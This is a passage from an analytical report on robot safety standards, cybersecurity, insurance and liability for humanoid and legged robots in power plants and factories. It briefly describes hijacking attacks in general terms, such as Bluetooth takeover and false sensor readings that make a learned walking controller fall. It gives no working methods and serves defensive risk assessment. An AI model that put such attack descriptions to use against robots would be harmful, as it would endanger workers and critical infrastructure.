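| Deal with security flaws | Provide updates under the Cyber Resilience Act, for robots sold from 11 December 2027 | Manage the remaining risk under NIS2 |
| Report an attack | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Report significant incidents |
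| Control high-risk AI | Meet the technical requirements | Oversee its use and keep logs, where the AI Act applies directly |
| Keep the electricity on if someone hijacks the robot | No specific duty | Plan for it under NIS2 |

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a robot legally becomes its manufacturer, so the power company can take on the maker's duties by accident. A modification is substantial if the maker didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Fitting a powered cutter to the humanoid's arm could qualify. A separate stop controller would normally reduce the risk, but a crude one that makes the robot collapse might count as a new hazard, so the company should agree the design with the maker first.

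European law now joins safety and security in one important case, an attack on a machine that could injure someone. The manufacturer has to consider such an attack in the same risk assessment as a mechanical failure. The old directive did not clearly require this. IBF Solutions similarly says that EN 50742, the standard written to support the rule on tampering, protects a machine's control functions and not its IT security in general.

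For operators, safety and security fall under separate laws. Workplace-safety law and NIS2 each require a risk assessment, but different departments usually write the two assessments and different authorities review them. The safety manager may assume that the robot follows its programmed limits, while the security manager may list it as another networked device. Both assessments could then satisfy the authorities even if neither covers the risk that an intruder makes the robot walk into a technician.

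The largest gap concerns attacks in which the robot disrupts the substation but injures nobody. An intruder could make the humanoid open a breaker and cut power to a town while it works perfectly as a machine. The Machinery Regulation defines a hazard by injury or damage to health, so the robot's maker might never have assessed this event. NIS2 requires the power company to plan for it, and a companion directive on the resilience of critical entities covers sabotage at the operators that governments designate. The company can't rely on the maker's risk assessment for this, however thorough, because only the company knows what each breaker supplies. It may also struggle to judge how thorough that assessment was, since no harmonised standard yet sets out what a safe humanoid has to do.

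## The unfinished safety standards for legged robots

An international working group is writing ISO 25785-1, the first safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It will cover quadrupeds, humanoids and wheeled robots that balance. As of December 2026 it is still a draft, so no laboratory can certify a robot against it. Buyers of legged robots currently have to piece together safety evidence from standards written for other machines.

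### Why the existing standards don't fit

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reviewed the existing standards on behalf of a study group of the IEEE, an engineering association. The group, which had over 60 members according to The Robot Report, found that the specialised robot standards all rest on the unstated assumption that the robot's base is bolted down or stays upright by itself. That assumption does not hold for legged robots, which may fall when their power goes off.

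The group found only one standard that doesn't exclude robots that balance, the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. It requires the robot to stay stable while travelling, but the only cause of instability it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

| Standard | What it covers | Where it stops for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots, mainly arms | Assumes a base that can't fall over |
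| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care and other service robots | Relies on stability tests for wheelchairs |
| UL 3300 | Service, information, education and entertainment robots in the US and Canada | Doesn't address industrial work |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Doesn't say how a robot should move, stop or fall |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that must balance | Excludes robots that a person steers, and hazards of nuclear use |

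ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the revised ISO 10218, treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The company that installs an arm adds the tool and the safeguards, then assesses the complete machine. The revision also absorbed earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. The two main methods in that guidance are for the robot to keep its distance and stop when somebody comes close, or to limit the force of any contact.

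Protective zones and force limits are both difficult to apply to a humanoid. Prather and Keller illustrate the first problem with a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, stretched in the direction it is moving. For the Figure 02, which is 1.68 metres tall, the zone would be about 3.4 metres across even when the robot stood still, which is wider than many corridors. Tech Briefs reports another objection to such zones, that a humanoid is useful because it touches things. The study group writes that nobody yet knows what force limits would be safe for a humanoid, because the existing ones apply to single arms.

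ISO 13482 requires makers to minimise the risk of a robot overturning, but doesn't cover robots that change their footing as they move. ISO was revising it when the study group reported. UL 3300 suits a robot that greets visitors in a lobby. Meeting its fire and electric shock requirements could still provide useful evidence about the safety of a legged robot's battery and charger.

The IEC 62443 series of standards has separate parts on the plant owner's security programme, the division of a network into zones, the supplier's development process and the security functions of individual components. It grades protection from level 1, against casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, against skilled attackers with extensive resources. An assessor could reasonably apply the parts on development and components to a robot's computers. Those parts address the kind of missing login check that let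 strangers control the Vision 60, but a robot that satisfied all of them could still fall on somebody when its battery fails.

Work on legged robots also separates safety from security. The study group lists cybersecurity among the risks of humanoids, especially those that guard public spaces, but its recommendations concern classification, stability and interaction with people. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards.

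### Who is writing ISO 25785-1, and how far they have got

The proposal was open for British comments until 12 April 2025, according to MTA, a manufacturing trade body. Novanta, which supplies robot components and takes part in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began that July on a three-year timetable. If the group keeps to its timetable, ISO will publish the standard in mid-2028.

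By June 2026, the technical committee's members were reviewing the text as a committee draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. This is the latest publicly confirmed stage, and the draft still needs a wider vote and final approval. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN, but manufacturers could use the resulting standard to help show compliance with EU law only after the European Commission had cited it.

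Robot makers hold several of the leading positions. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics chairs the working group, according to MIT Technology Review. Tech Briefs lists him and the project leader, Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics, among the leaders of the American delegation. The makers know the most about how these machines fail, and a workable standard would be hard to write without them. They also have an interest in requirements their own robots already meet. A power company that wants stricter requirements could join its national standards committee while the text can still be changed.

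### What the draft is likely to require

MIT Technology Review gives the best public account of the group's approach. If a person came too close, a robot would have a set time to reach a safe state instead of having to cut its power immediately. It might use that time to put down its load and get onto all fours before switching off. Vicentini said that the group wanted to standardise this goal, not the method of reaching it. Novanta likewise describes an effort to define safety outcomes and leave the technical method to the manufacturer.

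This approach suits a field in which designs change every year, but it also means that two certified robots could react differently to the same stop command. One might sit down on the spot, while the other takes two steps back first. A site with both would need separate instructions for each and would have to check that the second robot has room behind it.

The set time also lets an intruder keep the robot moving for a few more seconds, unless a separate stop controller like the one described earlier enforces the limit. It is unclear from the draft's published scope whether the standard will require such a controller. The scope refers to intended use and to misuse that the maker can reasonably foresee, but doesn't mention deliberate attacks.

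ISO's list of committees with access to the robotics committee's documents includes the international committees on nuclear instrumentation and on robots for electricity systems, so both industries can follow the work. The committees responsible for IEC 62443 and for the main IT security standards aren't on the list, although individual members of the working group may bring security expertise.

For critical infrastructure, the draft's exclusions matter as much as its timetable. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person, which would exclude Spot at Sellafield whenever an operator steers it. It also doesn't cover hazards related to nuclear environments, radiation, explosive atmospheres, underground use or strong magnetic fields. A quadruped that patrols a fenced substation by itself seems to be in scope, but even a certified one would need further assessment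 for use in a gas plant or cable tunnel.

The first part of the standard also covers only the robot itself. ISO plans to develop a second part separately, on integrating the robot into a particular application. An operator's hardest questions, such as which staircases the robot may use while people are on them, belong mostly in the second part.

### China's plan for a hundred standards

In August 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft plan to formulate at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover testing, key technologies, applications, safety and ethics. The ministry also wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply them.

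Two of the proposals could help plant operators directly. A common way of grading what humanoids can do would make manufacturers' claims easier to compare. A unique identifier for each robot could help owners trace which machines a newly published flaw affects, if each robot's record also included its software version.

The plan may help the power industry less than its size suggests. It defines humanoids by their human-like form, so it doesn't obviously cover quadrupeds, which make up most of State Grid's planned purchases. It also lags behind the government's push for deployment. In June the ministry helped launch an initiative that aims for the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, two years before the target date for the standards, so early buyers may own robots that predate the rules, as in Europe.

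### Why hours of safe operation prove so little

If a robot's dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). After *n* hours without a failure, the upper limit on *λ*, with 95% confidence, is the rate that makes this chance 5%. At that rate, *λn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n* failures per hour, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

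Functional-safety standards grade a protective function by how often it may fail dangerously. ISO 10218 typically requires Performance Level d, or fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, for the functions that guard against the highest risks.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | Upper limit on the hourly rate | Equivalent to one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 333 hours (two weeks) |
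| 65,000 | 0.000046 | 22,000 hours (two and a half years) |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 hours (114 years) |

Demonstrating that level by operation alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is about 340 years for one robot running continuously or nearly three and a half years for 100 robots. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

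The 65,000 hours in the table are the total that Agility Robotics has logged with its Digit humanoids, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The article doesn't report whether any dangerous failures occurred in those hours. Even if none did, the upper limit on the rate of such failures would still be 46 times too high. Earlier Digit models also had to work behind physical barriers, so their record is weak evidence about the new Digit 5, which Agility designed to work near people without barriers.

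Makers of ordinary safety equipment avoid this problem by calculating how likely the equipment is to fail, using known failure rates for relays, sensors and processors. They can also add a second channel in case the first one breaks. A learned walking or vision program has no comparable failure data, and it can do the wrong thing while every component works, for example by failing to recognise a technician kneeling behind a cabinet.

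Engineers can inspect a conventional program's rules and test the boundaries between them. In a learned program, millions of numbers together determine the behaviour, so engineers can infer little from one test about how the program will behave in a slightly different situation. The study group adds that a robot's stability depends on the combination of task, surroundings and controller, and that there are too many combinations to test. Nobody has shown that a humanoid that does well in standard tests will do equally well at real work.

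An hourly rate is a poor measure of falls because the risk depends on what the robot is doing. Prather and Keller suggest counting successes and failures for each kind of action. Suppose a quadruped climbs 10,000 flights of stairs without falling. By the rule of three, it could still fall up to three times in 10,000 flights, or about once every five and a half months at 20 flights a day. A site manager can use this figure, but not a record of 10,000 hours on a flat floor, to decide whether people may stand below the robot.

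All these calculations hold only if the robot and its conditions stay the same and nobody is trying to make it fail. A new walking model restarts the count, at least for the behaviour it affects. Surve and colleagues report that the attack by Shi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, made a quadruped fall in 87% of trials by feeding it a sequence of small false sensor readings. Ordinary operation would almost never produce that sequence, so a long safe record couldn't have revealed the weakness.

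In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, probably before ISO publishes its standard. Koetsier cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in systems for learning from failures. iMerit sells services of that kind, so the estimate may be biased in favor of its business. The comparison with cars is still useful because the car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The study group recommends a similar analysis for humanoids.

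For now, this is another reason to let a conventional scanner slow the robot when anyone comes near, since engineers can calculate the scanner's failure rate whatever program controls the walking. Balance is harder to separate from learned software, because such software often keeps the robot upright. A buyer should also read any certificate for the stop function carefully, because it may cover only whether the power reliably goes off and not where the robot lands.

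### A security score for three humanoids

Surve and colleagues tried to measure the security of humanoids with a scoring method called RISK-MAP. They collected 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences from the literature, sorted them into the seven layers described earlier, and then scored three humanoids.

The method calculates each attack's severity by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It drops attacks that don't apply to the robot. For each remaining attack, it multiplies how well each defence works in principle by how fully the maker has implemented it, then combines the results into a measure of coverage. The final score is the average coverage across the attacks, with severe attacks counting for more.

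Suppose encrypted commands would stop 75% of one attack, but the maker has only half implemented them, so they count for 37.5%. An intrusion detector that would stop 50% is also half implemented and counts for 25%. The method treats the two measures as independent, so 0.625 × 0.75, or 47%, of the attack gets past both, and the robot's coverage against it is 53%.

| Robot | Score | Main weaknesses |
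|---|---|---|
| Digit (Agility Robotics) | 79.5% ± 3.2 | Manipulated goals and timing |
| G1 EDU (Unitree) | 48.9% ± 4.1 | Unauthorised access, tampering while running, attacks on its AI models |
| Pepper (SoftBank) | 39.9% ± 2.8 | Replayed messages, denial of service |

These scores can't replace certification. They are based on data sheets, official documents and a standard deployment scenario, so a high score may partly reflect good documentation. UniBLEed depended on a cloud service that failed to check who owned a robot, a flaw no data sheet would list. The margins come from 1,000 simulations that varied the inputs by up to 25%, so they show how sensitive the scores are to small errors. They don't account for a maker advertising a defence that doesn't work at all, because every simulation would start from the same mistake.

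Assuming that defences work independently also overstates the protection of robots with many weak defences. Under this assumption, ten defences that each stop 20% of an attack give 89% coverage. If all ten run on the robot's main computer, an intruder with root access could switch them all off, reducing the actual coverage to zero.

Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores as a definitive ranking of dissimilar robots, because a simpler machine may score well only because it lacks features that attackers could exploit. Digit's high score is also little evidence that it is safe to stand next to, and at the time it had to work behind a barrier.

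The method is more useful as a checklist. An operator could take the 39 attacks, strike out those that don't apply and ask the maker what stops each of the others. A buyer would learn more from the answers, with test results attached, than from the percentage. A certificate is a different kind of assurance because an outside body examines the actual product against fixed requirements and can withdraw its approval if the product changes.

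### Evidence an operator can ask for now

The most useful document is a safety case, the structured argument that British nuclear sites already use. Each claim about the robot needs checkable evidence, and the argument should cover attacks as well as faults. Part of a safety case for a quadruped in a substation might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot can't exceed walking pace near people, even if an intruder controls its main computer | Testers with root access command full speed while someone measures the result |
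| The stop works when the normal network doesn't | Staff disconnect the Wi-Fi and press the stop while the robot stands, walks and climbs |
| A falling robot stays inside a marked zone | Films of repeated falls on each surface it will use |
| The site will hear about new flaws in time to act | A software parts list and the maker's record of past fixes |

The rule of three applies to these tests too. If the robot stays inside the zone in all of 60 falls, up to 5% of future falls could still end outside it, so the zone needs a margin. Sixty falls may also wreck a robot, so it makes sense to ask for the maker's test results first. The maker should state the surface, load and software version for each test. ASTM, an American standards body, has published more than 20 test methods for emergency-response robots, and laboratories regularly use them on quadrupeds.

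A penetration test, in which specialists try to break in with the owner's permission, should cover Bluetooth, the app, the cloud account and the sockets on the robot's body as well as the Wi-Fi. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, so a three-day test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a robot is secure. Ordinary IT tests often end once the testers control the computer, but with a robot the physical danger begins at that point. The operator should therefore also pay for a second exercise, in which the testers start with root access and try to make the robot hit a dummy or leave its permitted area.

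A software bill of materials lists every component in the robot's software and its version. When someone publishes a flaw in a shared component, the operator can use the list to find the affected robots within minutes. The list can also show that two robot models depend on the same code and would fail together. The European Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to prepare one but not to give it to customers, so the operator has to require it in the contract. The list won't reveal mistakes in the maker's own code, which caused the worst Unitree flaws. For a robot with a learned controller, it should also name the AI models and the source of their training data.

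Certificates under IEC 62443 are useful if they cover the relevant process or product. A certificate for the maker's development process shows that the company has a procedure for preventing and fixing flaws, and a component certificate shows that a particular device has certain protections. A certificate for the charging dock's network switch does not cover the robot, so the buyer should check the product name, version and security level on each certificate.

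Finally, the maker should share its operating record, with hours, falls and unexpected stops broken down by software version and terrain. A company with thousands of robots in service has far better data than any one customer could collect. If the maker refuses to provide this record or most of the other evidence, an operator can still make a much shorter safety case for using the robot somewhere like an empty, fenced yard, where nobody could be near it and it could not reach anything important.

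## Insurance and liability when a robot is hijacked

IT departments often record a risk as "transferred" to the insurer once the company has cyber insurance. This is reasonable for a stolen laptop, because one policy covers most of the likely costs. But a hijacked robot can injure somebody, break a machine and stop production within a minute, and these losses fall under separate policies with different exclusions.

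Recorded Future ends its May 2026 report with a hypothetical scenario in which ACME, a munitions maker, buys 100 humanoids from an overseas vendor for about half the price of an American model. The robots send video, sound and location data abroad from the moment they start, a detail that goes further than the published evidence on the G1. People within Bluetooth range then order one robot into a restricted area, and the command spreads to every robot within ten metres. ACME withdraws all 100 robots, stops production for weeks, pays fines and loses a government contract.

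Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks in that scenario. Suppose that one robot also knocks down a worker and falls against a shell-filling machine. Suppose too that the factory is in the European Union and that ACME's policies use London insurance market clauses. The amounts below are illustrative and do not come from Recorded Future.

| Loss | Illustrative amount | Policy ACME would try first |
|---|---|---|
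| The worker's injury | €1.5 million | Employers' liability |
| The damaged filling machine | €3 million | Property |
| Five weeks of lost production | €6 million | Cyber |
| Investigation and data recovery | €0.5 million | Cyber |
| Fines | €1 million | Cyber |
| 100 American replacement robots | €8 million | Cyber or property |
| The cancelled contract | €10 million | Cyber |
| Total | €30 million | |

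### The injured worker

Of ACME's losses, the worker's injury is the most likely to be insured. Employers' liability insurance covers a company's legal liability to employees who are hurt at work. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, publishes model clauses for them to use. All the employers' liability clauses in its list *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2025, updated March 2026) confirm cover for cyber causes. In some countries a state scheme compensates the worker instead.

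If the robot hits a visiting contractor, ACME must rely on its general liability policy. The wording of these policies varies more, as two of the association's clauses for Canadian policies show. *Cyber and Data Limited Exclusion 2* (2025) excludes losses from cyberattacks and computer faults but restores cover for "any ensuing third party bodily injury" and for physical damage to other people's property. *Cyber and Data Exclusion* (2025) makes no such exception. Even the limited exclusion does not restore cover for mental injury, so ACME might have to use its own funds to compensate a visitor whom a robot chased but never touched.

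### The damaged machine

ACME would probably have to pay for the filling machine itself. Until 2020, many property policies neither mentioned nor excluded cyberattacks, which insurers call "silent cyber". According to BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a British regulator pressed insurers to manage this exposure, and Lloyd's then required every policy to state clearly whether it covered cyberattacks. For ordinary commercial property and for power generation, the association's current list contains only exclusions, some with limited exceptions.

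The best known is the association's *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement* (2019), or LMA5400. It excludes any loss from a "Cyber Act", defined as "an unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving a computer system, and from a "Cyber Incident" (an error or system failure). It restores cover only for "any ensuing fire or explosion which directly results from a Cyber Incident", and only if no attack was involved.

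The exception matters a great deal in a munitions factory. If a robot drops a shell and starts a fire, the insurer pays for the damage when the cause was a software fault, but not when it was an intruder. The best evidence of the cause might be a log stored on the robot, which the fire could destroy. A copy kept elsewhere could determine whether the insurer pays for an entire building.

*Cyber Property Damage*, by the insurance broker Lockton, describes attackers who make robot arms collide and damage precision equipment. It reports that most property policies now contain cyber exclusions. Brokers earn money from selling the missing cover, but the wording of the exclusions supports Lockton's warning.

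A company can buy some of the cover back. The association's *Guidance Note LMA5668 and LMA5669* (2025) describes two extensions for terrorism and sabotage policies. One covers physical damage done by cyber means, and the other adds the resulting loss of business. Both have a lower limit than the main policy. The attack must meet the policy's definition of terrorism, sabotage or another insured act, so damage caused by an intruder who was only playing with the robot might not be covered. Some cyber insurers also pay for physical damage if the property insurer refuses because of a cyber exclusion, though BMS points out that waiting for that refusal can make the claim take longer.

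### Lost production, data and fines

Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (specimen dated January 2026), a good example of a cyber policy sold to British companies, excludes "any bodily injury, sickness, disease or death" and "any damage to, loss of use of, or destruction of any tangible property". It therefore can't replace the missing cover for the filling machine.

The policy covers profit lost while a computer system is down, even if the company shut it down voluntarily after a security breach. Withdrawing the robots could qualify, but only if an executive reasonably believes that the shutdown is necessary to limit "the economic impact of a Security Breach". A director who stops the robots to protect staff should therefore also record the economic reason for doing so.

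The insurer might argue that 100 idle robots are a "loss of use" of tangible property, which the policy excludes. ACME could reply that shutting down any computer means losing the use of its hardware, so this reading would make the promised cover almost worthless. ACME's argument seems better, but the wording is open to dispute.

The broken machine could also reduce the payout, because the policy doesn't cover losses from fire, explosion or "any other physical event, however caused". If repairs take three of the five weeks, the insurer could refuse €3.6 million of the €6 million, even though the missing robots would have stopped production anyway. The policy also excludes "a shutdown by order of any public authority for whatever reason", so the insurer could refuse the full €6 million if an authority ordered the factory to close.

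The policy would pay ACME little for its own stolen designs because it excludes the theft of trade secrets. It makes an exception when someone else claims that ACME failed to protect their secrets, so it might cover a claim by a government customer whose designs leaked. A Bluetooth hijack is plainly unauthorised access, but it is unclear whether the telemetry counts as a breach, because the maker's own software may have been sending the data under terms that ACME accepted.

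Known flaws can also jeopardise a claim. The policy excludes circumstances that an executive knew or should have known about before an agreed date, if they could reasonably lead to a liability claim. UniPwn has been public since September 2025, so a company insuring affected robots should tell its insurer about the flaw and how it has responded.

The policy covers fines from data protection authorities where the law allows insurers to pay them, but excludes most other government enforcement. ACME would probably have to pay a fine for weak security at a munitions factory itself. It would probably also have to pay most of the cost of new robots, because the policy covers "bricking", the industry's term for an attack that leaves equipment useless, and ACME's robots still work, even though the company no longer trusts them. The policy also covers some profit lost after bad publicity, but the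 government customer cancelled because of the breach itself, not the news reports about it.

Two other exclusions in the same policy matter more for an infrastructure operator. One excludes any loss involving a regional failure of a utility service, so a power company whose hijacked robot opened a breaker and blacked out a region might receive nothing from its cyber insurer. The other excludes radioactive contamination, which would be relevant to a robot at a site like Sellafield.

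### When the attacker works for a government

Tokio Marine HCC also excludes a "Cyber Operation", roughly an attack by or for a state, if it has a major detrimental effect on a country's essential services or on "the security or defence of that sovereign state". The exclusion is more likely to apply to an attack on a munitions maker, or on a large power station because electricity is an essential service, than to an attack on a single bakery.

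Other policies have narrower exclusions. The Lloyd's Market Association's notes on *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) describe a variant, LMA5567B, whose exclusion for badly affected states doesn't apply if the attack affects only the insured company. ACME should ask for that variant, since the attack in the scenario stays inside its factory.

The two sides could also argue about who carried out the attack. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) requires the insurer to prove that a state was responsible. This could be hard, because a short command sent over Bluetooth leaves little evidence of who sent it. The lack of evidence helps ACME in the end, but the dispute could delay payment for months while the factory needs money to reopen.

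On the illustrative figures, ACME could be fairly confident of recovering €2 million of its €30 million, for the injury and the investigation. If it won every argument about lost production, it would recover up to €8 million, less any excess. If the state-attack exclusion applied, it might recover only the €1.5 million for the worker.

### Exclusions for AI

Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI using standard forms from the Insurance Services Office. The product liability form, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a learning system, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses".

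A robot's voice assistant clearly fits this definition. A learned walking program might fit too, if a leg movement counts as a "response". The insurance broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, warns that the similar form for general liability may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. An insurer could therefore argue that, although a missing Bluetooth check let the intruder in, a learned program walked the robot into the victim. A court might well reject this, because a conventional walking program would have had the same result.

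The product liability form concerns the robot maker's insurance, not ACME's. It still affects ACME, because a claim against a small, uninsured maker may be worth very little.

Some policy wordings exclude much more. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed Lloyd's insurers an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, this would exclude claims from an attack on a robot that contains no AI if the attacker had used an AI model to find the flaw. The exclusion also names products "utilized by an Insured" that contain AI. Hopkins presented the clause as an example, so it doesn't show how many policies contain one like it.

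A speaker quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) called the new American insurance forms the "spark" of a boom in AI exclusions. A policy without an AI exclusion may still not cover an AI failure. The Lloyd's Market Association treats AI as software and therefore as part of a "Computer System", so an ordinary cyber exclusion can already apply. Where a policy contains neither exclusion, the company has what Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) calls "silent AI" exposure and may learn only after a loss whether it is insured.

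### What insurers sell for robots

Chinese insurers have moved fastest to cover robots. China Pacific Insurance announced China's first policy for the commercial use of humanoids in October 2025, according to (Re)in Asia (2025). Ping An and PICC also launched robot insurance that autumn. Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* reports that PICC's product covers both damage to the robot and liability to third parties, and includes cybersecurity incidents. zhangxinyue (2025) describes PICC's cover for system crashes caused by cyberattacks and faulty algorithms as a first in China.

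A single package like this could avoid some of the disputes that ACME faces with separate policies, but the published limits are small and the reports don't reproduce the exclusions. The only published price comes from Hubei province, where a university business incubator insured two 60 kg humanoids in November 2025, according to EHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025).

Specialist firms in the London market sell cover for AI failure. The limits in the last two rows of the table come from AgentInsured, a website that doesn't name its authors, so a buyer should confirm the limits. The figure for the parts maker comes from a repost on iTiger.

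| Cover | Published limit | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Two humanoids in Hubei, for one year | 500,000 yuan ($71,000) | 5,000 yuan ($707) per robot |
| Third-party liability in Suzhou, mainly for delivery robots (PICC) | 1 million yuan ($141,000) | None |
| A maker of humanoid parts in Ningbo (PICC) | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | None |
| AI failure (Armilla) | $25 million or more per organisation | None |
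| Generative AI liability (Testudo) | $9.25 million per company | None |

The Suzhou limit would cover less than a tenth of the cost of the worker's injury in the ACME example. The two London products have higher limits, but they were designed for AI that gives wrong answers or fails to perform. It isn't clear that either would pay when an intruder takes over a robot through Bluetooth and the AI correctly follows the intruder's commands. AgentInsured reports that the insurers Beazley and QBE cap AI-related payments at about 10% of the total limit in their cyber policies. A company with €10 million of cyber cover might have only about €1 million for a loss involving AI.

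### Why the price is hard to set

An insurer normally sets a premium by multiplying the estimated frequency of losses by their average cost, then adding expenses and a margin for bad years. If the Hubei limit applies to each robot, the premiums from 100 robots would pay for one complete loss a year, with nothing left for expenses. Nobody has enough claims data to know whether this is too much or too little. An expert quoted by zhangxinyue thinks such premiums are artificially low because they don't reflect how much each robot is used.

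Past losses would be a poor guide to the risk of hijacking, because a robot that is difficult to attack may become easy to attack within days if somebody publishes working attack code. Insurers also have no finished safety standard for legged robots to check customers against.

Shared flaws make the problem worse. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots of one model, owned by many companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a €100,000 loss. The average cost is €1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will hardly ever exceed €2 million. If they all come from one flaw that attackers exploit everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but €100 million in the year of the attack. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. It can limit this exposure by capping its total payout for any one model, but a cyber insurer could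 do this only if it knew which robots its customers owned.

The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in 2025 and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price. Many found the questions difficult because they had little data on how customers used AI and few claims to examine. The closest published scenario to a hijacked robot was a self-driving car whose error injures a passenger. Respondents rated its overall impact as low, although 27% thought existing testing was inadequate. The published percentages fit a group of 11 people, so 27% would be three of them. Their answers are informed opinion, but insurers can't use them to set a price.

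Without loss data, insurers have to ask about precautions. Hopkins suggests asking who checks the AI's output, what training its users receive, how contracts divide the risks, and what protects the system from cyberattack. A robot's owner can also expect to be asked how many robots share firmware, whether the stop control is separate from the main network, and how long the site can work without its robots. In March 2026 Chinese insurers were moving towards standard clauses, according to (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* (2026). Standard clauses would make claims easier to compare, though it will take years to collect enough claims.

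### Who is liable

The intruder is responsible for the attack but will probably never be found or be able to pay. The injured worker's lawyers would therefore consider suing three companies.

| Company | Possible reason for liability | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | It sold a robot that obeyed strangers over Bluetooth | It had supplied a fix that ACME did not install |
| Integrator, which set up the robots | It left Bluetooth on or removed a safeguard | It followed the maker's instructions |
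| ACME, the operator | It let robots with published flaws work beside people | It had taken reasonable precautions |

The worker's position against the maker is about to improve. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Germany's version takes effect on the same day (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). A robot that ACME received in November would still fall under the old rules.

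Under both sets of rules, the worker must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI and cloud software, is a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that a software developer counts as a manufacturer. If a separate company wrote the robot's walking program, the worker could sue that company too. If the maker is outside the EU, the worker can sue the importer instead of suing abroad.

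Several of the changes apply directly to hijacking. A court deciding whether a robot is defective must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. If the worker shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts could count as such a rule from January 2027. The maker also can't reduce what it owes the worker by showing that an intruder contributed to the injury.

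A maker's liability now also continues after the sale. Makers could previously argue that the defect didn't exist when they sold the product. Under the new directive, that defence fails if the maker controlled the software and didn't supply an update needed to keep the robot safe. The maker isn't liable for an update that the owner didn't install, so a site that isolates its robots from the internet should keep a record of every manual update. Claims generally expire after ten years, or 25 in exceptional cases, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*. A maker that stops issuing updates after five years could therefore still face claims for another five.

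The worker can also ask a court to make the maker disclose evidence, such as the safety log, which the robot's owner cannot access under the Machinery Regulation. The maker can still defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time, unless national law rules out this defence. This would be difficult to argue for a familiar error such as the G1's buffer overflow, but easier for a new way of manipulating an AI model.

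The directive helps ACME much less, because only people can claim under it, not companies, and it excludes property used solely for business. Compensation for the filling machine, the lost production and the cancelled contract therefore depends on ordinary negligence law and the purchase contract. If the purchase contract limits the maker's liability to the price ACME paid, ACME could recover at most €4 million (100 robots at half the American price) of the €28.5 million it lost apart from the injury. Before it buys the robots, ACME should negotiate a higher limit and ask for proof that the maker has insurance without an AI exclusion.

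## A worked risk assessment for one inspection robot

After a hijacking, insurers, authorities and lawyers would all ask the robot's owner for its risk assessment. Suppose a power company owns ten identical quadrupeds, two at each of five substations. Each robot weighs 35 kg, has no arm and charges in a shed beside the switchyard, the fenced area that holds the transformers and circuit breakers. Once a day it walks a round, reads 60 gauges and takes thermal images to detect overheating parts.

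The company and its figures are invented, but utilities already use robots to inspect substations. National Grid's *Spot robot dog carries out safety inspections* describes one at Sandy Pond, a Massachusetts substation at the end of a 930-mile power line from Canada. PROCESS Worldwide's *AI Mobile Robot to Advance Substation Inspections* reports a pilot at two substations in Connecticut.

### The fleet as ten IT assets

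The IT department uses the same scoring as the water company did for its laptops, and also accepts any risk of 6 or less.

| Event | Likelihood | Impact | Risk | Treatment | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a robot and reads its images | 3 | 3 | 9 | Encrypt the storage, which cuts impact to 1 | 3 |
| Malware puts a robot out of action | 3 | 2 | 6 | None | 6 |
| An intruder alters a gauge reading | 2 | 3 | 6 | None | 6 |
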